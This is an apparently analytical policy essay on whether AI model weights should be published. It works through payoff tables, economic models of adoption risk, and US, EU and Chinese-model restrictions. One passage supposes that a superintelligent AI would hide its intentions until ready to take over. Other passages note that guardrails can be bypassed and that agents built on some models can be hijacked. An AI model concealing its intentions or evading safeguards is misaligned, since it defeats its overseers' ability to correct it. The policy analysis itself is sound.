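Project Glasswing could supply data on the third if Anthropic and its partners recorded when each fix reached users. In the simulation, the fourth changes the case for controlled access more than the others do. It may also be the hardest to observe, because investigators rarely learn what an attacker could have done without the published model.

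## Which consideration should decide

Two regulators could agree on all six quantities that Commey lists and still choose different policies. One might accept a small chance of a very large loss in return for nearly certain benefits, while the other might refuse. Economists and safety researchers who argue about open weights disagree partly about whether to accept such risks. They also disagree about what is likely to happen, whose welfare counts and who should have to produce the evidence.

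### Five decision rules

Suppose a regulator can let a developer publish a model's weights at once (open), require early access for defenders before publication (staged), or allow only a hosted service (closed). In the benign state of the world, misuse stays at an ordinary level. In the bad state, somebody uses the model to cause a disaster. These invented payoffs measure total welfare in arbitrary units:

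| Policy | Benign state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 100 | −1,000 |
| Staged | 80 | −300 |
| Closed | 50 | 0 |

The regulator could follow any of these rules:

- Maximise expected value: weight each payoff by its probability and choose the policy with the highest total.
- Cap expected harm: rule out every policy whose expected loss exceeds a limit, then choose the most beneficial of the rest.
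- Avoid the worst outcome: choose the policy whose worst payoff is least bad.
- Put growth first: choose the policy that does most for economic growth.
- Put the spread of power first: choose the policy that leaves control over AI in the most hands.

With a cap of 10 on expected loss, the rules give these answers at three probabilities of the bad state:

| Rule | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
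| Expected value | Open | Staged | Closed |
| Cap on expected harm | Staged | Closed | Closed |
| Worst outcome | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Growth first | Open | Open | Open |
| Power first | Open | Open | Open |

At 5 per cent, for example, open is worth 95 − 50 = 45, staged is worth 76 − 15 = 61 and closed is worth 47.5. The expected losses are 50, 15 and 0, so only closed meets the cap. The last two rows assume that publication does the most for growth and for spreading power, which is disputed.

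Under the expected value rule, the regulator switches from open to staged when the probability reaches about 2.8 per cent, and from staged to closed at about 9.1 per cent. Suppose one expert puts the probability at 2 per cent and another at 10 per cent, and the regulator trusts them equally. The average is 6 per cent, so the regulator chooses staged, which neither expert would choose.

A cap suits a regulator who trusts estimates of harm more than estimates of benefit. DeepSeek's requirement of a margin below its red lines is a rule of this type. The cap can sacrifice a lot of value, since at 5 per cent it replaces a policy worth 61 with one worth 47.5. Its level is also hard to justify. A cap of 20 would permit open release at 2 per cent and staged release at 5 per cent. And if the cap applies to each release separately, small increments can add up, as discussed earlier.

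The rule of avoiding the worst outcome requires no probabilities, which is attractive when nobody can estimate them. But a regulator following it would choose closed even if the chance of disaster were one in a million, giving up 50 units to avoid a tiny risk. The choice also depends on which disasters the regulator thinks of. The regulator might add a state in which a company or government uses its control of the best models to entrench itself, with payoffs of 60 for open, 0 for staged and −800 for closed. The worst outcomes would then be −1,000 for open, −300 for staged and −800 for closed, so the regulator would choose staged.

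A rule that puts growth first could favour closed access if exclusive profits paid for much faster progress. Few people would keep following this rule, or the one about power, no matter how high the risk became. Someone who puts growth first but would stop at a 10 per cent chance of disaster is applying a cap on risk and should state what it is.

### Disagreement among economists

In Mozilla's undated letter, *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI*, 30 economists and associated experts urge governments and companies to promote open source AI rather than restrict it. Susan Athey, David Autor and Claudia Goldin signed, as did several people whose research appears in earlier sections, including Frank Nagle, Steve Tadelis and Abhishek Nagaraj. The signatories expect openness to help new firms enter the market and to let charities build tools when closed models cost too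 much. They also point to encryption, which politicians once feared would help criminals. They judge that the harm has been small compared with the economic benefits of a secure internet.

The signatories distinguish product safety from protection against malicious use. They think openness generally helps developers make their own products safe, but they acknowledge "vigorous debate" about whether it helps malicious users. They imagine competition agencies supporting open models while security agencies limit misuse with as little damage to openness as possible.

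The letter nevertheless concludes that the benefits will come "for very low cost". It contains no estimate of expected harm, so this conclusion must assume that misuse will stay limited. Its idea of openness also includes transparency and interoperability, so some of the promised benefits might survive a restriction on weights.

Neither Daron Acemoglu nor Charles Jones signed the letter, though that doesn't show they disagree with it. Both have published models that give reasons for caution about AI in general.

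#### Slower adoption of a faster technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back. Society initially believes a disaster will come with probability μ, and becomes more optimistic with each year that passes without one.

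A sector should adopt the new technology when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

The left side is this year's gain in output, where Q_N and Q_O are the qualities of the new and old technologies, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, and α is how well the new technology suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss from being unable to switch back, where λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives if one is coming, η is the chance that the sector can't switch back, δ measures the damage, and ρ is the discount rate.

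In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 per cent chance of an eventual disaster, an average wait of 20 years if one is coming, and a 50 per cent chance that a sector can't switch back. After 40 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming has fallen to about 3 per cent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

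A better technology should spread more slowly because the damage it can do grows with its abilities. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, permanent damage that grows by 2.6 per cent a year has a present value of about 71 times the first year's damage. At 3.8 per cent growth, the multiple is 500. Rapid growth also makes waiting less of a loss, because most of the benefits lie far in the future.

This result applies only when the damage would exceed the technology's output. When the damage would be smaller, faster growth speeds up adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman also note that adoption should be faster if regulation or other means can prevent misuse, and they ask readers to interpret their conclusions with caution.

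Their model concerns the use of AI, which can also spread through closed services, so it doesn't directly show whether weights should be published. But it suggests a reason to prefer hosted access at first, since a provider can in principle refuse risky uses while allowing others, whereas publication lets every sector, and criminals, adopt the AI model at once. The probability of irreversibility, η, may also be closer to 1 for published weights, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 doubles the expected loss.

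#### Learning by waiting or by using

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) instead examines the case where regulators learn from real-world use. Delay then postpones both the benefits and the discovery of harms, which generally favours faster adoption. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the paper, describes this as reversing the precautionary argument.

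Gans signed the economists' letter, but his argument doesn't necessarily support immediate publication. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Project Syndicate), he recommended small experiments that identify harms while people can still limit the damage. A hosted service or a staged release allows such experiments, although some dangers may appear only after many people have modified the weights.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, reach a compatible conclusion by a different argument. They find that a tax equal to the harm a firm imposes on others, which economists often recommend, doesn't achieve the best outcome when developers have different beliefs about the risk and the regulator can't observe those beliefs. They propose that the regulator allow immediate release or require a limited trial, and decide after any trial whether to release the system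 or withdraw it. For open weights, the trial has to come before publication.

#### Growth and the risk of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. The answer depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. It plays the same role as ε in the distributional weights described earlier. At γ = 1, doubling consumption always adds the same amount of wellbeing. At γ = 2 or more, wellbeing approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

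The next table gives the largest one-time risk of extinction that would be acceptable, compared with growth of 2 per cent a year without AI:

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At γ = 2 or 3, even infinite riches justify only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger one, because they don't lose value as extra consumption does. Jones also finds that poorer people should be more willing to gamble than richer people, since they gain more from higher consumption. These figures illustrate the reasoning and aren't forecasts. In *'The AI Dilemma'*, Houlden (2024) extended the analysis to pauses in AI development. According to a 2025 correction, a pause could be optimal in some cases.

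Jones's question is whether to use advanced AI at all. Publishing weights would add only part of the growth and part of the risk. For small changes, the condition in Jones's simpler model reduces to

extra risk of extinction < percentage gain in consumption / 6

Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth six times yearly consumption ($250,000 divided by about $40,000). A permanent gain of 1 per cent would therefore justify an extra risk of at most 0.17 per cent. The choice of γ hardly matters for a gain this small.

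Nagle and Yue's $24.8 billion of possible savings is about 0.02 per cent of world output. Even if publication produced a permanent gain of that size, it would justify an extinction risk of only about 1 in 30,000. Savings on AI bills therefore can't outweigh an extra risk of extinction unless that risk is tiny. An effect on research could be worth far more, so this calculation doesn't show that publication is unwise.

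### Disagreement among safety researchers

Elizabeth Seger and 21 co-authors, including the economist Anton Korinek, made an early case for caution in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accepted that openness had so far brought large net benefits for most software and AI. But they expected some future models to be too dangerous to publish, "at least initially", and thought these might become safe to publish later as society's defences improved.

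Their main reason was that they expected AI to favour attackers more than ordinary software does. When someone finds a flaw in open software, a programmer can often fix it. Flaws in AI models are harder to study and repair, users may not install an improved version, and an attacker has good reason to keep the old one. In the Hugging Face and Firefox cases described earlier, models were used to investigate an attack and to attack other software, so neither case directly tests this argument about flaws in the models themselves.

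Seger and colleagues also questioned how far publication spreads power. They separated four meanings of democratising AI: letting more people develop, use, profit from and govern it. Publication helps most with development and least with governance, because the public still has no say in what large companies build. They suggested spreading power over these decisions through citizens' assemblies, elected oversight boards and regulation by democratic governments.

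Developers have since published models far stronger than any that existed in 2023, and the evidence in earlier sections includes no catastrophe caused by published weights. That counts somewhat against Seger and colleagues' advice to assume that the next generation might pose extreme risks. It is much weaker evidence about the models of 2026, because their cyber abilities are new.

Stanford HAI's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), published a few months after Seger and colleagues' report, called for closer attention to the harm that openness adds. In a joint document published by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society agreed that it was no longer accurate to treat decisions about weights as an ideological debate.

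Many safety proposals now fall between open and closed release. Özcan and colleagues would make the degree of openness depend on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* favours stricter conditions for more capable models, and suggests that some future weights might go only to verified users. These proposals are closest to a cap on expected harm.

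#### The case for staying neutral

Some people who worry about AI don't want to fight over open weights. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from the summer of 2026, describes most AI safety organisations as having stayed "quietly neutral". This is one writer's impression, not a survey result.

The author is also neutral, and doubts that open weights will be sustainable in the long run. But the author argues that governments rarely act before a disaster and often overreact after one, so campaigners should push for early action only when the first disaster would leave no chance to respond. The author thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI would be such a disaster, because the system would hide its intentions until it was ready. But criminal hacking would cause visible damage long before society collapsed, and governments would then ban open weights.

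Biological attacks are harder to fit into this argument. According to the post, AI will probably make them slightly more effective before it makes them vastly more effective, which would give some warning. But the post acknowledges that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there may be no attempts between those two stages.

Another problem with waiting for a warning is that a ban after the first disaster wouldn't recall the weights that caused it, or any stronger ones published since. The argument for waiting therefore works best if the first disaster is small and the models already published can't cause a much larger one.

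### Facts and values

These disputes differ in how much evidence could help:

| Dispute | Could evidence settle it? |
|---|---|
| How soon others will publish an equivalent model | Largely |
| Whether use reveals dangers that testing misses | Partly, by comparing tests with later incidents |
| Whether publication speeds up growth or spreads power | Partly, though the effects take years to appear |
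| How likely a catastrophe is | Only partly, because there are few relevant cases |
| How much future people's welfare counts | No |
| Whether a government should count foreigners' welfare | No |
| Which decision rule to use | No, though the rules sometimes agree |

People can change their positions when the facts change. In 2016, the Astral Codex Ten author opposed OpenAI's plan to be open, assuming that anybody with a leading model could build a better one. Training now needs so much computing power that most people who download a model can use it but can't advance the frontier, which the author finds less frightening.

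**Discounting and future people.** Caring more about the future can favour either more or less caution, as the first section showed. If AI raises only consumption, a lower discount rate reduces Jones's acceptable risk, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. For infinite consumption at γ = 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. But if AI also halves the death rate, a lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because many future generations would live longer.

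Jones's calculation treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, because nobody would be left to recover or have descendants. They would accept less risk than the table allows. Evidence about how long a harm would last can't settle how much an unborn person's life should count.

**National or global welfare.** Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* judges restrictions by their effect on the United States. That can lead to a different answer from a global test. Suppose the payoffs for open and closed in the earlier example divide between a country with an AI developer and the rest of the world as follows:

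| | Open, benign | Open, bad | Closed, benign | Closed, bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's country | 30 | −500 | 40 | 0 |
| Rest of the world | 70 | −500 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | −1,000 | 50 | 0 |

If everyone uses expected value and must choose between these two policies, the developer's country prefers closed weights even when there is no danger, because it collects most of the fees. The rest of the world prefers open weights until the chance of the bad state reaches about 10.7 per cent, whereas a global regulator would switch from open to closed at about 4.8 per cent. At 8 per cent, the rest of the world would want the weights published even though publication lowers expected total welfare.

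The national test can also favour openness. Brookings considers a thriving domestic supply of open-weight models essential to American leadership, and its argument would be much weaker for somebody who didn't care which country led.

### The burden of proof

When evidence is limited, the decision often depends on who has to provide it. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only when it poses an unacceptable risk that they can't reduce in a less burdensome way. Stability AI's head of public policy made a similar argument in IEEE Spectrum in early 2024, asking governments to assess the risk that remains after other protections and the harm of restricting a model by mistake. Stability AI publishes models, so it had an interest in the outcome.

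Seger and colleagues put more of the burden on the developer. They want a rigorous risk assessment before publication, including tests of how users could modify the model. If the assessment finds a serious threat that the benefits don't outweigh, they recommend another form of release by default.

A standard of proof is in effect a probability threshold. In the payoff example, open is better than closed only if the chance of the bad state is below about 4.8 per cent. A regulator who restricted publication only when disaster was more likely than not would allow it at a 40 per cent chance of disaster, when the expected value of open is −340. If the regulator instead demanded proof that the chance was below 0.1 per cent, publication would be blocked even at 1 per cent, when the expected value is 89 for open and 49.5 for closed. The right standard depends on how bad each mistake would be.

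AI Frontiers also recommends that regulators count their confidence in an estimate as part of the risk. But for a regulator who uses expected value, an uncertain estimate leads to the same expected loss as a firm one if both average 1 per cent. Low confidence is a reason to look for more evidence, and it can favour waiting when publication is irreversible. The article's claim that the best models gave malicious users only negligible advantages dates from August 2025, before the cyber tests described earlier.

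The two sides disagree less about procedure than about the default. AI Frontiers accepts that governments could require independent evaluations before release and a documented decision that considers foreseeable risks. Developers have the best access to their unreleased models, so it seems reasonable to make them pay for the evaluations. Regulators could then bear the burden of showing that a restriction would prevent more harm than it caused.

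### How each side can answer the other

The best argument against precaution is that a restriction may not prevent the disaster. Suppose another developer's release would cause it anyway, so that keeping the weights closed also yields −1,000 in the bad state. Publishing them is then better in the benign state and no worse in the bad one, and none of the five rules favors keeping them closed on safety grounds.

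R Street Institute's *Model Panic* supports this reply with a case in which several coordinated AI agents reproduced one of the restricted Claude Mythos Preview's abilities. Broadband Breakfast's *Risks of Open Source AI Also Exist in Closed Systems* quotes Nagle saying researchers can get round closed models' guardrails "quite easily". If so, the bad state under closed access is worse than the payoff table assumes.

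Supporters of caution can answer that whether substitutes exist depends partly on policy, since one rule could cover several developers. They can also object to considering only open and closed release. In the example, staged release keeps 80 per cent of the benefit of open release and has 30 per cent of the loss.

On power, supporters of openness have a strong reply to Seger and colleagues' proposals for democratic oversight. A company can abolish an oversight board, and a government can capture a regulator, but neither can easily take back weights that people have downloaded. This irreversibility protects users here, although it makes publication dangerous in other cases. AI Frontiers warns that without such protection, "digital feudalism" could result, in which businesses and public agencies have to rent essential tools from a few companies.

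Those who side with Seger and colleagues can reply that old weights give little protection against a company with much better new ones. People who hold the old weights would also need computers to run them, and chip and cloud suppliers could still put pressure on them. How much power people gain by downloading weights is therefore partly a factual question, and the answer may change with the gap between open and closed models.

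The regulator doesn't have to settle the dispute over rules when they lead to the same decision. In the payoff example, expected value and the cap both lead to open release when the chance of the bad state is below 1 per cent, staged release when it is between about 2.8 and 3.3 per cent, and closed weights when it is above about 9.1 per cent. Better evidence could move the regulator's estimate of that chance into one of these ranges. Outside them, the regulator has to defend both its estimate and its choice of rule.

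## How particular restrictions fare on these measures

Every decision rule in the previous section needs an estimate of what a restriction would prevent. For a real proposal, that estimate depends on details such as who must comply and whether foreign developers can keep publishing.

In July 2024, NTIA advised the US government not to restrict open weights for the time being. It found too little evidence either to justify limits or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence, compare it with thresholds, and act if the risks grew. This resembles the advice to wait and learn, except that publication continued while the government monitored the risks.

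### US policy since 2024

The US government has mostly left Americans free to publish weights. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted published weights. In November 2026 the department issued a new rule rescinding the earlier one, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to publish weights.

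The first US export control on particular AI models applied to closed ones. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

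After the release of Kimi K3 in July, US officials considered procurement limits and security warnings to discourage the use of Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) adds that in 2025 the Commerce Department had examined a stronger measure, putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would block American access to their technology without a licence. By mid-October 2026 the department had listed none of them over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). In November, Reuters reported that officials were discussing a disclosure rule and had still taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, Hindustan Times).

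### The letters of July 2026

On 22 July the Little Tech Association, a new lobby group for small technology companies, asked the administration not to cut off Chinese open-weight models. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, signed the request along with 178 other founders and companies. They argued, in a passage JP Schnapper-Casteras quotes for the Atlantic Council, that a ban would "function as a tax on intelligence" while foreign competitors kept access to every model.

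Their letter allows for some restrictions. According to Exame's *'Imposto sobre IA'* (2026), it would let the government limit publication by American developers after showing that publication itself creates a material risk and that narrower safeguards wouldn't be enough. They also accept stricter requirements for Chinese-controlled models in government systems and critical infrastructure.

The letter's main evidence is a survey of founders linked to Y Combinator. Exame reports that nearly half of the responding companies run most of their production work on open-weight models, mainly through American hosts or on their own hardware. The Atlantic Council article says only that nearly half use such models to power their products, which is a weaker claim. Nobody has independently verified the figure. It also covers open-weight models from every country, and it doesn't show what the companies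 would lose by switching. One signatory, the founder Suhail Doshi, predicted that hundreds of companies would die at once, but he buys cheap models himself, and his prediction is weak evidence of what the losses would be.

The second letter appeared on Microsoft's website on 24 July, and by 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it. The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition in models, chips and applications, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They claim that outside scrutiny makes AI safer and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They want public investment in computing and shared datasets, and no "premature restrictions".

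Many signatories would profit from cheap models. Nvidia sells the processors and Dell sells the machines that run them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator back companies that build on the models, and CrowdStrike sells security software that benefits when defenders have strong models. Not Boring's *AI is Oil, Not God* puts nearly all the signatories in one of two groups, those that make open-weight models and those whose products sell better when models are cheap. OpenAI, which also signed, is harder to place because most of its revenue comes from closed models.

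Anthropic, which didn't sign, sells access to closed models, so a ban on cheap rivals would probably bring it customers and benefit its investors. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026) cites PitchBook data showing that Anthropic and OpenAI received over 60 per cent of the venture capital committed to US start-ups in the first half of 2026.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against the ban that would help the company most. He said in the company's statement that barring American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He agreed with the letter about access, competition and control but rejected its claims about safety, giving the example of a virus that attackers might build quickly while defence takes years.

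The measures Amodei does support also serve Anthropic's interests. He wants tighter controls on chips going to China and action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on a more advanced model's outputs). Both would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. He also supports mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, which would cost Anthropic money too, though a large company can afford it more easily than a small one.

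The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had pushed hardest for curbs on Chinese models. That is compatible with Anthropic's denial that it wanted a ban, since chip controls are also curbs. Anthropic's objection to the June order is more awkward for the company. The Next Web notes that Anthropic argued other companies' models had the same capability, and supporters of open weights make much the same argument about substitutes.

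Statements that go against a company's interest deserve more weight. These include Amodei's opposition to a ban and the acknowledgment in the second letter that nobody can easily trace or reverse modified weights. The two sides disagree about whether publication helps defenders more than attackers, and each side's position is consistent with what it sells.

### Three restrictions compared

The table gives the likely effects of three restrictions if the United States adopted each one alone.

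| Effect | Ban on publishing any weights | Testing above a capability threshold | Bar on Chinese models | What anyone has measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price and access | Fewer American models to download; Chinese ones remain | Little change for most users; delay for the strongest models | Higher prices for American users | Spending if open-weight users moved to closed models, in 2025 |
| Concentration | Fewer American open developers | Small rise if testing costs deter newcomers | Rise in the US market | Shares before any restriction, on one platform |
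| Investment | Unknown sign | Probably small | More revenue for US developers, higher costs for firms that build on models | No direct estimate |
| Safety work | Loss of new American weights | More evidence before release | Loss of foreign weights, unless researchers are exempt | No causal estimate |
| Harm | Small reduction while others publish | Larger reduction if other countries join | Little less misuse; some protection for users' own systems | Capabilities and flaws, but not harm prevented |

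### A general ban

Nobody prominent in the July dispute openly asked for a ban on all publication. A US ban would stop releases such as Meta's Muse Glimmer and Nvidia's Nemotron, but not releases from China, which produces the strongest open-weight models in 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, says the National Institute of Standards and Technology identified a model from Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Because such models would remain available, a US ban would prevent very little harm today by the standard of marginal risk.

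The ban would matter more if a leading American developer that keeps its models closed decided to publish the weights of its best one. But a capability threshold would also block that release, while still allowing a harmless model that reviews contracts.

Nagle and Yue estimate that replacing open-weight models with closed ones would cost users worldwide at most $1.23 billion a year, which is a rough guide to the price effect. A US publication ban would cost less at first, because users could keep downloading Chinese models. The cost could rise over time as American open-weight developers closed or moved abroad.

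A ban has the advantage of simplicity, because an inspector can see whether a company has published weights, whereas a safety test can miss a dangerous model. Somebody who thinks that tests catch few dangers and that a catastrophe is fairly likely might accept a ban, provided other countries joined it. In the United States, a ban would also face a constitutional question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, and recommends free-speech protections in any licensing scheme.

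### Testing above a capability threshold

Anthropic wants both open and closed models to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, with an exemption for less capable models. But it doesn't specify in its statement a threshold or what should happen when a model fails, and most of the welfare effects would depend on those details.

Even if a rule treats hosted and open-weight models equally, the same model could pass testing as a hosted service and fail it as a download. A tester can reasonably examine a hosted model with its safeguards on, since the developer controls them. With an open-weight model, the tester has to try removing the safeguards first, because downloaders can do the same. The House committee puts the cost of removing them from Zhipu's model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

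The exemption protects small developers. Suppose a full set of tests costs $5 million. This would add 5 per cent to the cost of a model that took $100 million to train, but double the cost of a $5 million model. If the threshold exempts the cheaper model, testing hardly affects market entry, except for newcomers trying to build frontier models.

#### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act already limits its exemption for open-source models to those that don't pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

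A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations per active parameter per token. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for any one token, so it would reach the threshold after about

10²⁵ / (6 × 104 billion) = 16 trillion tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so a model of K3's size could easily exceed the threshold. K3 might not qualify for the exemption anyway, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require large commercial users to make a separate agreement.

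The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Developers may still publish the weights, but they must show that they have dealt with the risks, which is harder when they can't control the weights after publication.

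The Act also lets the Commission order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. Such an order can't retrieve copies of published weights, so for open-weight models nearly all the protection has to come from the assessment before release.

Computation is only a rough proxy for danger. Amodei points out that distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch, so a distilled model could be dangerous and still fall below 10²⁵ operations. A test of abilities would catch it, but would have to be run on models that the threshold was meant to exempt from testing.

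There seems to be no estimate of how many releases the EU rules have delayed or how much harm they have prevented. A threshold should burden users less than a ban, since most can do their work with models below it. Its benefit depends heavily on who else adopts it. According to the House committee, an unnamed American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. If the comparison is right, a threshold that bound only American developers would have delayed general access to this capability by about five months. The developer competes with Zhipu, so an independent test would be better evidence.

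### A US bar on Chinese models

Proposals to bar Chinese models differ greatly in scope. Senator Josh Hawley proposed an early, broad version that would have prohibited imports of Chinese AI technology. Those from late 2026 are narrower:

- The China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. It has exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.
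- Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten named Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. It also covers models substantially derived from theirs.
- The House committees' report of 20 November recommends a ban in federal systems and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* counts 12 recommendations in all.
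- The disclosure rule would make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models.

In mid-October, CTB with Zhou Zhou described the first two as proposals, and in November Reuters was unsure whether the disclosure plan was gaining support.

**Price and access.** The House report itself finds that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative at the price and performance that customers want. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists an open-weight model that scores just below Anthropic's Fable 5 on a capability index and costs 30 per cent as much. A customer who had to switch from that model to Fable 5 would pay about 3.3 times as much per token. This is an upper estimate of the price rise, because many customers could choose something cheaper, such as Beam, which the American start-up Reflection AI released in October. Mozilla signed the second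 July letter.

**Concentration.** Chinese models made up about two thirds of usage on OpenRouter in July 2026. If they disappeared from the American market, the concentration index among the remaining developers would exceed the 1,800 threshold unless at least six of similar size were left. A rule limited to federal systems would have a much smaller direct effect, but a company that sells the same software to the government and to private customers may find it easier to remove Chinese models from both versions.

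**Harm from misuse.** Amodei's objection applies fully here. The House report describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A US rule on what American companies may use would not have stopped that attacker.

**Harm to the user's own systems.** A model can also damage the organisation that adopts it, and a domestic rule can prevent this whatever happens abroad. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* cites a 2025 CrowdStrike test in which mentioning topics such as Tibet made DeepSeek-R1 up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe security flaws. It also cites a CAISI evaluation in which attackers could hijack agents built on DeepSeek's models 12 times as often, on average, as agents built on leading American ones. There is no public evidence that the Chinese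 state has planted a backdoor, though one would be very hard to find.

Differences in the size of the externality give a welfare reason for treating users differently. If a Chinese model writes flawed code for a restaurant's booking page, most of the loss falls on the restaurant, which can weigh that risk against the model's lower price. If the model runs part of a power grid and fails, other people lose their electricity. Because this externality is much larger, a ban on use in critical infrastructure can pass a welfare test that a ban on all commercial use fails.

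A developer's nationality is still a crude guide to its models' security. In the same CAISI study, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, which suggests that developers can fix the problem. A security test would show whether a particular Chinese developer had done so, though it couldn't rule out a hidden backdoor.

Rules on derived models are also hard to enforce. Anysphere built Composer 2, a model in its coding tool Cursor, on a version of Kimi, and customers can't easily tell when a model is derived from another. Requiring disclosure would burden users less than a ban, and it would produce data on a practice that the House committees found hard to track. Officials reportedly also want disclosure to embarrass companies into changing suppliers, so it might still affect prices.

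### Leakage

Leakage is the part of the targeted harm that continues because people get the restricted model elsewhere. A national rule can't recall copies or stop foreign releases, so leakage can be very high for models that anyone can download. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that restrictions would burden American start-ups while leaving the models available to everyone else.

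Let H be the yearly harm that people would do with a model, L the share of it that leaks, and C the yearly cost of the restriction to legitimate users. The net gain is

(1 − L) × H − C

and the restriction passes only if L is below 1 − C/H. Suppose H is $400 million and C is $100 million, both invented. The restriction then passes if leakage is below 75 per cent. If it is 95 per cent, the rule prevents $20 million of harm at a cost of $100 million.

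Supporters of restrictions can reply that leakage is rarely total. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication if they target the right chokepoints, and hosting is an obvious candidate. Eight processors are enough to run Kimi K3 but far more than most people own, so a rule that stopped reputable companies from hosting it would keep it from many casual criminals. In Commey's simulation, opportunistic misuse had the largest effect on how policies ranked, so deterring it could matter even if sophisticated attackers carried on.

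But honest users depend on the same hosts. If a hosting rule reduced leakage from 95 to 60 per cent and left C at $100 million, the example's loss of $80 million would become a gain of $60 million. If it also raised C to $180 million, because small companies lost their only practical access, the result would be a loss of $20 million. A hosting rule therefore works best when hosts can refuse suspicious customers and keep the others. The case for such a rule weakens as models of the same ability become small enough to run on ordinary computers.

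Limiting the supply of computing power may be more effective than limiting downloads, since it acts before a foreign developer has any weights to publish. The Commerce Department's November rule would restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad once it is published in the Federal Register, which had not happened by 18 November. But limiting computing power would also slow the development of harmless Chinese models that the rest of the world uses.

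An international agreement would reduce leakage most directly. Amodei says that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons because they threaten it too. China's proposed export ban on dangerous cyber tools and Alibaba's decision to withhold its flagship model suggest that the United States would not have to be the only source of restraint. A domestic testing rule could give negotiators a working method to offer. It could also make agreement harder if foreign developers meanwhile won customers from restricted American ones, so a government counting on an agreement should account for the harm of failing to get one.

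### Scheduled releases in return for an antitrust exemption

The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, proposes a policy that would increase publication. Leading American laboratories have asked Congress to protect them from antitrust liability when they cooperate against security threats and distillation. The institute's proposal would require any laboratory that used this protection to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

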